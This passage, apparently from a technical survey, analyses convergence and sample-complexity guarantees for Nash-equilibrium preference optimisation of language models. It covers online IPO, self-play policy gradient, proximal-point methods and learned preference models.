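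### Online IPO is self-play in another form

Uniform sampling is one choice of s with a useful interpretation, and sampling from the current policy is another. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that when the current policy produces both the pairs and the opponent, the expected gradient of the loss is proportional to the self-play gradient.

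This identity holds for networks as well as tables. Let D(y) = log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) − P(y ≻ π_θ)/β. Differentiating the loss gives

2 E[(D(y) − D(y'))(∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y'))].

The two answers are independent and ∇log π_θ averages zero under π_θ, so the cross terms vanish and the expression equals 4 E[D(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]. The quantity −βD(y) is the penalised win rate g(y) from the discussion of vanishing gradients, and E[g(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] is the gradient of the payoff against a frozen copy of the policy. A gradient step that lowers the loss is therefore a self-play step with a different learning rate. Tiapkin and colleagues note that individual sampled gradients also match, apart from scaling and clipping.

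The identity depends on which policy generates the answers. Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples answers from a geometric mixture proportional to π_θ^(1−c) π_ref^c. Its gradient is no longer proportional to the gradient of the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, although the two have the same stationary points. At such a point, the mixture is the equilibrium of the game with penalty β/(1 − c), but the trained policy is generally not the equilibrium of the original game.

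A language model cannot sample this mixture exactly, so Calandriello and colleagues mix the two models' scores one token at a time. The exact mixture gives a first token less probability if the two models assign different probabilities to what follows it. Mixing token by token leaves out this reduction.

Calandriello and colleagues also show that, over all policies, the gradient of the online IPO loss is zero only at a policy that satisfies the equilibrium's fixed-point equation. They conclude that the regularised equilibrium minimises the loss. Tiapkin and colleagues describe this as convergence without a rate, but the propositions concern only stationary points and expected gradients, and do not show that training reaches the equilibrium. The sampled answers and the opponent change with the policy, so there is no fixed loss that falls at every step.

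In rock, paper, scissors, online IPO can fail to converge even though the only stationary point is the equilibrium. With the uniform reference policy and β = 0.01, the current policy is almost uniform near the equilibrium, so an online IPO step is almost a mirror-descent step. At a learning rate equivalent to η = 1, online IPO spirals outwards as mirror descent does. It converges locally if η is below about 0.24, but this limit does not follow from the identity. The identity also means that, for a network, online IPO can stall or cycle wherever self-play does.

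## Which convergence proofs cover parametrised policies directly?

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that self-play gradient steps on the parameters θ bring the final policy close to the full-space equilibrium. Their theorem covers tabular softmax policies for a single prompt, and restricted classes that meet several conditions on how the parameters affect the answer probabilities. Common ways of training a language model violate at least one of those conditions. The basic theorem also requires a KL penalty so strong that the reference policy is already close to equilibrium. A second version of the method removes this requirement, but its guaranteed convergence rate is very slow in the worst case.

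### Self-play policy gradient

In each round, self-play policy gradient freezes a copy of the current policy as the opponent and takes one gradient step against it. Against an opponent μ, the policy's loss is

J(θ; μ) = P(μ ≻ π_θ) + β KL(π_θ, π_ref).

If ĝ_t is an estimate of the gradient of J(θ; π_t) at θ_t, the update is

θ_{t+1} = 𝒯(θ_t − γ_t ĝ_t),

where γ_t is the step size and 𝒯 is an optional correction of the parameters, explained below.

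The estimate uses one comparison for each pair of answers. Draw a prompt x and two independent answers y and y' from π_t, and ask a person which is better. Let p be 1 if the person prefers y and 0 otherwise, and let

A = 1/2 − p + β [log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π_θ(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))].

The pair then contributes

½ [∇log π_θ(y|x) − ∇log π_θ(y'|x)] A,

and ĝ_t is the average over a batch of B_t pairs. If π_θ still equals π_ref and the person prefers y, then A = −1/2, and the step favours y over y'. Averaged over all pairs, the contribution equals the exact gradient. As noted earlier, online IPO has the same sampled gradients apart from scaling and clipping, so the results below apply to it too.

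A can be very large, because π_θ may assign high probability to an answer that π_ref almost never gives. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore clip A to [−M, M]. This limits how far a single pair can move θ, but it also slightly biases the estimate.

### What the proof assumes

The proof makes five assumptions.

1. **Lipschitz parametrisation.** A small change in the parameters makes a small change in the policy: ‖π_θ − π_θ'‖₁ ≤ G‖θ − θ'‖. For a tabular softmax policy, G = 1 is enough.
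2. **Smoothness.** The gradient of J changes at a rate of at most L as θ changes.
3. **Approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality.** For some m > 0 and ε_PL ≥ 0, ‖∇J(θ; π_θ)‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2m · exploitability(π_θ).
4. **Improvement operator.** The correction 𝒯 never increases exploitability.
5. **Gradient bias and noise.** Clipping shifts the average of ĝ_t by at most ε_grad, and the variance of the noise falls like 1/B_t.

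The proof relies mostly on the PL inequality. With ε_PL = 0, the gradient can be small only where the policy is close to equilibrium, which rules out every false stationary point described earlier. Exploitability here is measured against all opponents, including those outside the class, so the slack ε_PL accounts for the exploitability that the restriction causes. If the gradient is zero at a policy with exploitability E, then ε_PL must be at least 2mE.

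A tabular softmax policy satisfies the inequality with ε_PL = 0, but its m is β times the square of its smallest probability. A policy that plays paper with probability 10⁻⁶ has an m of at most 10⁻¹²β. Tiapkin and colleagues use 𝒯 to keep all the probabilities away from zero. In the simplest case, whenever an answer's probability falls below τ times its reference probability, 𝒯 raises it to that level and subtracts the same amount from the answer with the highest ratio of current to reference probability.

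Moving a total probability of δ in this way lowers the win rate by at most δ and reduces the KL penalty by at least βδ log(1/τ). Exploitability therefore cannot rise if τ ≤ e^(−1/β) and τ is small enough that the answer losing probability stays at or above its reference probability. With β = 0.1 and three equally likely reference answers, the largest allowed τ keeps each probability above about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

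### The theorem and its error floor

Suppose βm ≥ G². With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), the theorem gives

exploitability(π_t) ≤ (1 − m/(4L))^t · exploitability(π_0) + 3ε_PL/(2m).

The first term falls at a geometric rate. The second is a floor that more training doesn't lower.

If 𝒯 makes no correction and the gradient is zero at a policy with exploitability E, the bound's floor is at least 3E. A restricted equilibrium can be such a policy. In the earlier example with two prompts and one shared parameter, the equilibrium's exploitability over all policies is 0.046 at β = 0.1 and equal shares, so the bound could not fall below 0.14 even if all the other conditions held. In the two-token model at β = 0.1, self-play stops at a policy with exploitability of at least 0.48, so the floor is above 1.4 and the bound is uninformative.

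### How the moving best response enters

Let V*(μ) be the smallest loss that any policy can reach against μ, whether or not it is in the class. The exploitability of π_t is then E_t = J(θ_t; π_t) − V*(π_t). V*(π_t) changes whenever the policy does, unlike the minimum of a fixed training objective. The proof accounts for this in three steps, shown here without 𝒯 and with γ for the step size.

1. Keep the opponent at π_t. By smoothness, the step changes the loss by at most −γ ∇J·ĝ_t + (γ²L/2)‖ĝ_t‖².
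2. Now change the opponent to π_{t+1}, and let ν be the best response to π_{t+1} over all policies. The KL terms cancel, and exploitability rises by at most Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y Σ_y' [π_{t+1}(y|x) − π_t(y|x)] [π_{t+1}(y'|x) − ν(y'|x)] P(y ≻ y' | x).
3. This sum is at most half the product of two L1 distances. The distance between π_{t+1} and π_t is at most Gγ‖ĝ_t‖. Since exploitability equals β KL(π_{t+1}, ν), Pinsker's inequality limits the distance between π_{t+1} and ν to √(2E_{t+1}/β).

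Together these give

E_{t+1} ≤ E_t − γ ∇J·ĝ_t + (γ²L/2)‖ĝ_t‖² + γG‖ĝ_t‖ √(E_{t+1}/(2β)).

The last term comes from the moving best response. For a small exact step, the progress is about γ‖∇J‖² and the last term is about γG‖∇J‖√(E_t/(2β)). If ε_PL = 0, the PL inequality gives ‖∇J‖ ≥ √(2mE_t), so the progress is at least 2√(βm)/G times the last term. Under the condition βm ≥ G², this ratio is at least 2, so the moving best response cancels at most half the progress. For very small steps, a ratio above 1 is enough, and βm > G²/4 guarantees that.

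Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether such a condition is necessary for training or only for their proof. The earlier example of online IPO at β = 0.01 shows that, for a table of scores, it is not necessary near the equilibrium.

### Do the batches have to grow?

In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, noise ξ in the gradient adds an average error of order γ²‖ξ‖², while progress is of order γ, so smaller steps make the noise negligible. In the bound above, the moving best response adds an error of order γG‖ξ‖√(E_t/β). This error and the progress of about γmE_t are both proportional to γ, so the bound stops guaranteeing progress once E_t is of order G²‖ξ‖²/(βm²), whatever the step size.

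The proof gets round this by reducing the noise itself. It uses batches of about (t + 8L/m)/m pairs and steps of about 4/(mt) once t is large. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exploitability then falls towards a floor of

(6 log(e/δ)/m) · (ε_PL + (15/7) ε_grad²).

Tiapkin and colleagues describe the extra noise term as intrinsic to the problem, but it may only reflect how the proof handles noise, because the proof bounds the term's size without using its sign. To first order in γ, zero-mean noise leaves average exploitability unchanged. For a tabular softmax policy, exploitability is a smooth function of the scores, so the average increase due to noise is again of order γ². Fixed batches with shrinking steps should then be enough for a guarantee on average exploitability.

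### Rates for two kinds of policy class

For a restricted class with many prompts, the theorem relies on the Fisher information matrix,

F(θ) = E[∇log π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x)ᵀ],

where the average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. For a small parameter change v, the number vᵀF(θ)v is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new policies. A class is Fisher-nondegenerate if vᵀF(θ)v ≥ m_F‖v‖² for some m_F > 0 and every v, so that every direction in parameter space changes the policy. The proof also requires ‖∇log π_θ(y|x)‖ ≤ M_g for all prompts and answers, and a limit on the second derivatives of log π_θ.

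The parametrisation must also be compatible with the preferences, meaning that the penalised win rates g(y) from the discussion of vanishing gradients are close to a weighted sum of the entries of ∇log π_θ(y|x) plus a constant for each prompt, with the same weights for all prompts and answers. ε_bias bounds the average squared error of this fit on the worst answers to each prompt.

For a single prompt, the log-linear classes with bilinear preferences described earlier have ε_bias = 0, because the win rates and the KL term are linear in the features. Compatibility requires a linear fit at every policy that training may visit, whereas realisability requires one only at the equilibrium.

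Under these conditions, G = M_g, m = βm_F²/(2M_g²) and ε_PL = ε_bias m_F²/M_g². The table lists the resulting rates for a target error ε, with constants and logarithms omitted from the first two rows.

| | Tabular softmax, one prompt | Fisher-nondegenerate class, many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Comparisons | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Clipping level M | grows like log(1/ε) | grows like 1/√ε |
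| Remaining error | none | 12 log(e/δ) ε_bias/β |
| Condition on β | βm ≥ 1 | β ≥ √2 M_g²/m_F |

For ε = 0.01, the number of comparisons is of order 10⁴ for the tabular case and 10⁸ for the restricted class, a difference caused by clipping. With many prompts, the proof assumes only that the average of log²(1/π_min(x)) is finite, where π_min(x) is the smallest probability that π_ref gives any answer to x. Keeping the bias small then requires a higher clipping level, which increases the noise. If the average of 1/π_min(x) is also finite, both kinds of class have the faster rates. If fixed batches are enough, as argued above, the tabular case needs only about 1/ε comparisons.

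### How strong the penalty has to be

For K equally likely reference answers, the constants that Tiapkin and colleagues give for the softmax case turn the condition βm ≥ 1 into

β e^(−1/β) ≥ K(K + 1).

With three answers, β must be about 13. The first batch then contains about 140,000 comparisons, and reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 25,000 steps with exact gradients. With a thousand answers, β must be about a million.

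With a penalty this strong, there is almost nothing to learn. For the reference policy, the win rates in the earlier formula for exploitability lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds its exploitability by 1/(8β), which is less than 0.01 at β = 13. The theorem therefore applies only when the reference policy's exploitability is already below 0.01 before training.

The condition for Fisher-nondegenerate classes is just as demanding. The diagonal entries of F(θ) sum to the average of ‖∇log π_θ(y|x)‖², which is at most M_g². With d parameters, the sum is also at least d·m_F, so m_F ≤ M_g²/d, and the condition requires β to be at least √2·d. For 131,000 parameters, the size of the rank-16 adapter for one matrix described earlier, β would have to exceed 185,000. The reference policy's exploitability would then be below 10⁻⁶.

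### The proximal-point method

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the lower bound on β by solving a series of easier games. Round k of the proximal-point method keeps the penalty for leaving π_ref and adds a penalty for leaving the previous policy π_k, with weight β/η. The number η is the step size of the outer rounds. The two penalties combine into one:

β KL(π, π_ref) + (β/η) KL(π, π_k) = β(1 + 1/η) KL(π, π̃_k) + constant,

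where π̃_k is the geometric mixture proportional to π_ref^(η/(1+η)) π_k^(1/(1+η)). Each round is therefore an ordinary regularised preference game with reference policy π̃_k and the stronger penalty λ = β(1 + 1/η). For example, η = 0.01 makes the penalty 101 times as strong. Self-play policy gradient solves this inner game approximately, and its solution becomes π_{k+1}.

The original equilibrium π* does not change, because the additional penalty pulls towards a policy that itself moves towards π*. If each inner game is solved exactly, comparing π* with π_{k+1} in that game gives

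β(1 + 1/η) KL(π*, π_{k+1}) ≤ (β/η) KL(π*, π_k).

The comparison uses the fact that π* scores at least 1/2 against π_{k+1} in the original game. Dividing both sides by β(1 + 1/η) shows that each round cuts the divergence by a factor of at least 1 + η. This holds for any β and η. Koriyama and Liang's similar guarantee limits η but doesn't require solving a game in every round. Unlike COMAL, the method is designed to find the equilibrium of the regularised game.

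A small η makes λ large enough for the inner training to satisfy λm ≥ G², so the developer can keep a small β in the original game. The reference policy π̃_k changes from round to round, so the proof also has to show that the probability of any answer under π̃_k never gets too small, which it does by bounding how far log π_k can move from log π_ref. For β ≤ 1, Tiapkin and colleagues obtain the same dependence on ε as in the table above.

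The constants are much worse than the rates suggest. With three equally likely reference answers and β = 0.1, the bounds in the proof allow some probabilities in π̃_k to be about e^10 times smaller than in π_ref. If the uniform policy is the reference point for 𝒯, the softmax condition then requires λ of about 66,000, so η is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The proof allows for small errors in the inner games and guarantees that the bound on divergence shrinks by a factor of only 1 + η/2 per outer round. Reducing the bound a hundredfold therefore takes about six million outer rounds, each with its own inner loop. Under the improved EGPO bound for exact tabular updates, the same reduction takes 26 rounds at the same β.

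Errors in a restricted class can also grow. The outer rounds need a policy whose penalised win rates are nearly equal for all answers, but the inner training sees only gradients in θ. The proof therefore assumes that a small parameter gradient implies a small gap between the penalised win rates, up to an error. For Fisher-nondegenerate classes this error is 2ε_bias. The final bound on exploitability multiplies it by at least

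(4/β) · (5/(2β²) + 1/η).

At β = 0.1 and η = 0.01 the multiplier is 14,000, and an ε_bias of only 10⁻⁴ leaves a bound above 2.

### Nash Prox, the practical version

Nash Prox trains a network on pairs of its own answers. With p as before and β_target = β/η, it minimises the average of

[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') − (p − 1/2)/λ]²,

where

ℓ(y) = (β/λ) log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + (β_target/λ) log(π_θ(y|x)/π_target(y|x)).

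This is the online IPO loss with two anchors. In the method that the proof covers, π_target is the previous outer policy and stays fixed during the whole inner loop. Nash Prox instead updates the target after every gradient step:

θ_target ← (1 − κ) θ_target + κθ.

With a constant κ, the target follows the policy with a delay of about 1/κ steps, which replaces an inner loop of that length. Tiapkin and colleagues also report better results when κ falls over time as 1/(ct + 1), so that the target depends on a growing span of past training. For c = 0.3, which they used in one experiment, the parameters in the target come, on average, from a point about 77% of the way through training so far.

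The theorem does not cover the moving average. In its proof, the anchor stays fixed within each separate inner game, but the moving average changes the anchor before any inner game is solved. Averaging parameters gives a geometric mixture for log-linear policies, but generally not for networks.

The update in Nash Prox also has no correction 𝒯 and no clipping, and it doesn't require growing batches. The experimental settings are far from those in the proof too. The experiment with c = 0.3 uses β_target = 10β, so η is 0.1. By the paper's rule of thumb, c = 0.3 corresponds to about three outer rounds. With η = 0.1, three rounds reduce the theorem's bound on divergence by only about 14%, so the theorem doesn't explain any larger improvement in practice.

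### Earlier proofs for zero-sum games

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, study multi-step games in which each player has its own softmax table. They add an entropy bonus with weight β. In a one-step game, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The players update their policies in turn, and one takes much smaller gradient steps than the other. The player taking larger steps can therefore stay close to its best response, which avoids the difficulty of having one policy play both sides.

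For a fixed β and a good enough starting point, the final policies converge to the regularised equilibrium at a geometric rate. If β shrinks like k^(−1/3), where k counts the steps, the policies approach the equilibrium of the original game with an error of the same order. Reaching an error of 0.01 then takes about a million steps, ignoring constants. These results assume exact gradients.

The PL constant in this proof also depends on the smallest probability in the policy, but the proof has no correction like 𝒯. Zeng, Doan and Romberg instead assume that the regularised equilibrium gives each action at least a fixed probability, however small β becomes. They then show by induction that the policy's probabilities stay bounded away from zero during training. In a preference game, the assumption fails whenever one answer beats all the others, because the equilibrium approaches a policy that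 always gives that answer as β shrinks. Their method still converged in a simulated game with a deterministic equilibrium, so they suspect the assumption is an artefact of the proof.

In *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) let both players update at the same time and at the same speed. They start from the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher matrix. This makes the length of a step depend on how much the policy changes, which avoids the slow progress on rare answers. For a softmax table, their update is the mirror-descent update with the same constant added to every score.

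The constant does not affect the policy, but the scores may grow without limit while the policy converges. In one of their examples, the best policy picks one action 73% of the time and the other 27%. If a developer caps the scores at 80, both reach the cap and the policy becomes an even split. Pattathil and colleagues remove the constant and prove that the scores then converge too. Under further assumptions, they extend the result to some linear classes with fewer parameters than actions. Parameter convergence matters more for such classes than for tables, because a developer can monitor the parameters but cannot list the probabilities of all answers.

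### Do language models meet the conditions?

The direction that causes this drift also violates Fisher nondegeneracy, because moving the parameters along it leaves the policy unchanged, so m_F = 0. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore need a separate proof for tabular policies.

A language model has the same redundancy in its output layer. Adding one vector to all the token vectors w_v changes every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Fisher matrix is therefore singular whenever training adjusts those vectors freely, unless the model also uses them as input embeddings. Low-rank adapters have another redundancy, because replacing B by BS and A by S⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged for any invertible matrix S. Tiapkin and colleagues use rank-16 adapters in their language-model experiments, so the theorem does not apply to those runs.

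Fixing some parameters could remove known redundancies. Tiapkin and colleagues also cite work showing that Fisher nondegeneracy holds for certain exponential families and certain neural policies. But a positive m_F may still be tiny. A network with 7 billion parameters would need λ ≥ 10¹⁰ by the argument above. At β = 0.1, this means an η of about 10⁻¹¹ and about 900 billion outer rounds for a hundredfold reduction.

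The Lipschitz and smoothness conditions fail for many layered networks if the weights are unbounded. The slope in a of the earlier policy, which plays paper with probability σ(ab), is b/4 at a = 0, so no single G bounds it for all b. Bounding the weights would fix this, but the correction that enforces the bound must not increase exploitability. The correction for softmax tables changes the probabilities of individual answers, which a network with shared parameters generally can't do.

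The conditions on the answers are easier to meet in principle. A maximum length makes the set of answers finite, and a softmax output gives each of them a positive probability. But the smallest of these probabilities, π_min, is extremely small. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, log(1/π_min) is at least 5,880, and its square is about 35 million. The number of gradient steps in the proof grows with the square of the average of log²(1/π_min), which contributes a factor of about 10¹⁵. If the reference policy samples only from the ten most likely tokens, π_min is zero and the condition fails, unless the game excludes the answers that the policy can't give.

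Compatibility is the hardest condition to combine with the others. Tiapkin and colleagues argue that an expressive enough parametrisation can make ε_bias small. With N prompts and K answers each, a policy has N(K − 1) free probabilities. A class needs at least that many parameters to make ε_bias zero for all possible preferences, but it can have no more than that to keep the Fisher matrix nondegenerate. Only a class with exactly N(K − 1) parameters, the same number as a full table without redundancies, can do both. A language model has far fewer, so ε_bias can be zero only if human preferences happen to match the directions in which its parameters can change the answer probabilities.

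## What is guaranteed when preferences are learned from limited data?

With enough comparisons, a learner can find a policy with low exploitability if the true preferences belong to a known class of models, the data cover the pairs of answers that matter, and some routine can solve the learned game over all policies. Real networks do not meet the last condition. If the routine can return only policies from a restricted class, more data cannot remove the loss caused by that restriction.

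### Two errors that add up

Let P̂ be a preference model learned from data, and P̂_β the regularised payoff computed from it. Suppose a solver returns a policy π̂ with exploitability κ in this learned game, so that P̂_β(π̂ ≻ π') is at least 1/2 − κ for every π'. The KL penalties are the same in the learned game and the true one, so the two payoffs differ only in their win rates. Therefore

exploitability(π̂) ≤ κ + max_π' |P̂(π̂ ≻ π') − P(π̂ ≻ π')|.

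A restricted policy class can make κ positive even when P̂ is exact. In the earlier example with two prompts and one shared parameter, the restricted equilibrium has κ = 0.046 at β = 0.1 and equal shares. A poor preference model makes the other term positive, even if the policy is a full table of probabilities.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, assume that κ is zero. They use an equilibrium oracle, a hypothetical routine that takes any preference model and returns the exact equilibrium of its regularised game over all policies with the same support as π_ref. They bound the number of comparisons a learner needs, but not the computation the oracle would require. The bounds below come from the corrected version of the paper, because the first version had a technical gap.

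### Which preference models can the learner consider?

Ye and colleagues give the learner a finite list of N candidate preference models and assume that one of them is exactly right. This assumption is realisability applied to preferences instead of policies. In every candidate model, the probability that the first item in a pair is preferred and the probability that the second is preferred must also sum to one.

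The assumption is less plausible for some classes than for others. Three answers can form a cycle, with each preferred to the next with probability 2/3. Every Bradley–Terry model then gives the preferred answer in at least one pair a probability of 1/2 or less, an error of at least 1/6. A language model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner can represent the cycle.

Ye and colleagues trained pairwise and Bradley–Terry models from the same starting points and data, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the pairwise version picked the right winner in 94.8% of reasoning pairs, compared with 87.8% for Bradley–Terry. The two were within two percentage points on ordinary chat, hard chat and safety. The result on reasoning is more convincing because the training settings had mostly been tuned for Bradley–Terry.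 But the test can't establish realisability, which requires exact probabilities, because it counts only how often a model picks the right winner.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

When the learner has a fixed set of n comparisons, solving the game for the best-fitting model is risky because the oracle may return a policy that exploits the model's errors on pairs that rarely appear in the data. Ye and colleagues guard against this in three steps.

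1. Find the candidate P̂ that makes the observed comparisons most likely.
2. Keep every candidate P whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the n pairs in the data, are at most log(N/δ).
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case payoff over all opponents and all the candidates that remain.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy satisfies

exploitability(π̂) ≤ 4 √(2C log(N/δ)/n).

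The coverage coefficient C compares errors that matter with errors that the data can reveal:

C = max_{π', P} [P(π* ≻ π') − P̂(π* ≻ π')]² / E_D[(P(y ≻ y' | x) − P̂(y ≻ y' | x))²].

The maximum is over all opponents π' and candidates P, and E_D averages over pairs like those in the data. C is large if a candidate can match P̂ on the data but differ from it in how well π* does against some opponent.

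Good examples of the best answer are therefore not enough. Suppose answer a beats every other answer, but the data contain no comparison between a and b. Unless the class links that pair to other pairs, the learner cannot rule out that b beats a.

For a million candidates and δ = 0.01, an exploitability of 0.1 requires about 59,000 × C comparisons. If the candidates are all possible parameter settings of an 8-billion-parameter network with 16 bits per parameter, log N is about 9 × 10¹⁰ and the requirement rises to about 3 × 10¹⁴ × C. Many settings give almost the same model, so counting near-identical models as one would lower this figure.

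### Do real comparisons cover enough?

Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models. They cite a training run in which the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model averaged more than e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, when one supplied training data for the other.

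C depends on the candidates as well as on these figures. If there are only two candidates and they differ by the same amount on every pair, almost any data is enough to tell them apart, and C is at most about 1.

If all the answers in the data come from π_ref, the bound also holds with C replaced by e^(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1. This is because the proof needs coverage only for π* and for an opponent that is a best response to π* under some candidate model. By the best-response formula, each of these two policies gives any answer at most e^(1/β) times its probability under π_ref.

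At β = 1, about 440,000 comparisons would then guarantee an exploitability of 0.1 for a million candidates. This is only a small improvement on the reference policy, whose exploitability is already at most 1/(8β) = 0.125. At β = 0.1, where the reference policy can be more exploitable, the number of comparisons needed is about 3 × 10¹³.

### Choosing which answers to compare

A learner that can collect new comparisons does not have to rely on the coverage of old ones. In each round of the online algorithm from Ye and colleagues, the learner fits P̂_t to all comparisons so far and uses the oracle to compute the equilibrium π_t of P̂_t. It then chooses a second policy, called the enhancer, and collects m comparisons between answers from the two policies.

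The enhancer is the opponent π' for which the win rate of π_t is most uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is

Γ_t(π_t, π') = max_P |P(π_t ≻ π') − P̂_t(π_t ≻ π')| / √(λ + Σ_{s<t} E_s[(P − P̂_t)²]),

where E_s averages over the pairs compared in round s and λ is a small positive constant. The ratio is high if some candidate disagrees with P̂_t about this match while agreeing with it on past data.

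The eluder coefficient d is the largest total that min(1, Γ_t²) can reach over T rounds, for any sequence of policy pairs. It limits how often new pairs can surprise the learner. If T is at least 2d, some round must have Γ_t² ≤ 1/2. In that round no opponent has a higher ratio, because the enhancer maximises it, so P̂_t is accurate for every match that π_t could play. With the smallest such T and

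m = 18T log(2TN/δ)/ε²,

at least one round produces a policy with exploitability at most ε. For a million candidates, T = 20, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 800,000 comparisons per round and 16 million in total.

For language models, Ye and colleagues replace the oracle with online IPO, and the enhancer with the best of several answers from the current policy, chosen by a tournament. Picking the best of four can make an answer at most four times as likely. If a strong answer has probability 10⁻⁶, the substitute will rarely find it, whereas the enhancer in the theorem could choose it at once.

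### What breaks when the oracle is restricted?

The offline proof uses the full policy space in three places. The learner must be able to choose π*, the opponent must be able to choose the true best response to π̂, and π* must score at least 1/2 against every opponent. If both players are limited to a class, the same steps give a weaker result:

exploitability within the class ≤ (1/2 − v) + statistical error,

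where v is the best worst-case payoff that a policy in the class can secure against the class. The statistical error now depends on how well the data cover the policy that secures v, instead of π*.

If the class has a restricted equilibrium, v is 1/2 and only the statistical error remains. In the earlier two-token model without a penalty, v is 4/9, so an error of 1/18 remains even with unlimited data. Opponents outside the class can add the approximation loss discussed earlier.

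The online theorem has a further problem, because a restricted enhancer explores only matches against its own class, so P̂_t may stay wrong about answers that policies in the class rarely give. The oracle may also be impossible to implement efficiently, because finding even a first-order equilibrium in a restricted class can be PPAD-hard.

### Exploration with and without an oracle

ENPO, the algorithm from Nan and colleagues described earlier, needs neither an equilibrium oracle nor a preference model. Besides its explorer policy, it has a training term that raises the probability of the policy's recent answers, which keeps each new policy close to the last. Its regret over T rounds grows like √T, with a factor polynomial in 1/β instead of exponential.

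The constants in the bound are so large that, even with the most favourable values of the other quantities, reducing the average regret to 0.1 at β = 0.1 takes about 10¹⁵ rounds. Round t also needs about t³ comparisons, because the algorithm re-estimates the win rate of each of about t² stored answers against t new ones. Nan and colleagues did not try to minimise this number. The theorem also replaces the oracle's unrestricted policies with a finite class that must contain almost every mirror-descent target.

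Their second algorithm, BENPO, uses the oracle and a class of N preference models again. The sum of its duality gaps, measured over all policies with the same support as π_ref, is at most of order

d log(TN/δ)/β.

The average gap therefore falls at a rate of almost 1/T. An earlier logarithmic bound from Lee and colleagues has a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. Nan and colleagues leave open whether any method can achieve logarithmic regret without an oracle that solves games.

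The faster rate comes from the KL penalty, which limits a rival's gain from an error of e in the learned win rates to order e²/β. Exploration keeps the sum of these squared errors small.

This argument requires π̂ to be an exact equilibrium over all policies, or at least over a convex class. In a nonconvex class, a rival policy may exploit the error without extra penalty, as on the earlier curve of policies with equal divergence from π_ref. The gain can then be of order e, and the faster rate no longer follows.

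### When no candidate model is right

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the realisability assumption, but only for rewards. The learner gives an answer to each prompt and receives a noisy score, so there is no game against an opponent. Policies are again unrestricted. The misspecification level ζ is the largest error that the best reward function in the class makes on any prompt and answer.

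With N reward functions of eluder complexity d, the total regret over T rounds is of order

[d log(NT/δ) + Tζ²]/β.

The average regret approaches a floor of order ζ²/β. For ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that is 0.025 times a constant. The algorithm needs ζ as an input, because it adds ζ to its uncertainty estimate. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses and selecting among them.

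For tasks with H steps, the floor on average regret is of order H³ζ²/β, where ζ now bounds the error in estimated values at each step. If each token of a 500-token answer counts as a step, H³ is 125 million.

Hong and colleagues leave preferences to future work. For a game, the earlier bound for approximate preference formulas gives a partial answer. If P̂ is within ζ of the true preference probability on every pair, the exact equilibrium of the learned game has exploitability of at most ζ²/(2β) in the true game. In the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the best Bradley–Terry model has ζ = 1/6, so the bound is 0.014 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 0.1.

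However, the learner may not find the model with the smallest worst-case error, because maximum likelihood selects models by their average fit to the sampled pairs. When every candidate is wrong, the selected model can depend on the policy that produced the data, as it does for Bradley–Terry rewards.

### Choosing among samples instead of training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* avoids the limits of a trained policy class by not training a policy. For each prompt, its Best-of-Nash method draws k answers from π_ref and compares every pair with a preference model. It then uses linear programming to find the equilibrium of the resulting game, and samples one of the k answers with the equilibrium probabilities. An equilibrium always exists because mixtures of the k answers form a convex set.

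Two other quantities now limit the result. The preference-model error ε(x) is the square root of the average squared error on pairs of answers drawn from π_ref. The universal coverage is

C_uni(x) = max_π Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x).

A policy that always gives π_ref's rarest answer attains this maximum, so C_uni(x) is one divided by the probability of that answer under π_ref. In the game, which has no KL penalty, the exploitability on that prompt is at most 1.5 ε C_uni if k is at least 4C_uni log(2/ε).

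For three equally likely answers and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.225 and the method needs 45 samples. For a thousand equally likely answers, the bound is below 1/2 only if ε is less than 1/3,000. The method would then need about 35,000 samples and 600 million comparisons.

No method that relies on the same preference model can do much better in the worst case. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* proves this with K equally likely answers and a model in which y₁ narrowly beats all the others. In truth, y₁ may be the best answer, or y₂ may narrowly beat it. The model is wrong about only one pair, so its average error is small, but the learner cannot tell which answer to give. For small enough ε, exploitability is at least εK/(4√2) in some such case.

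When preferences follow a reward function, the best possible error grows only with the square root of the coverage coefficient, and the data need to cover just one comparison policy. In the preference game, however, the learner has to guard against every opponent.

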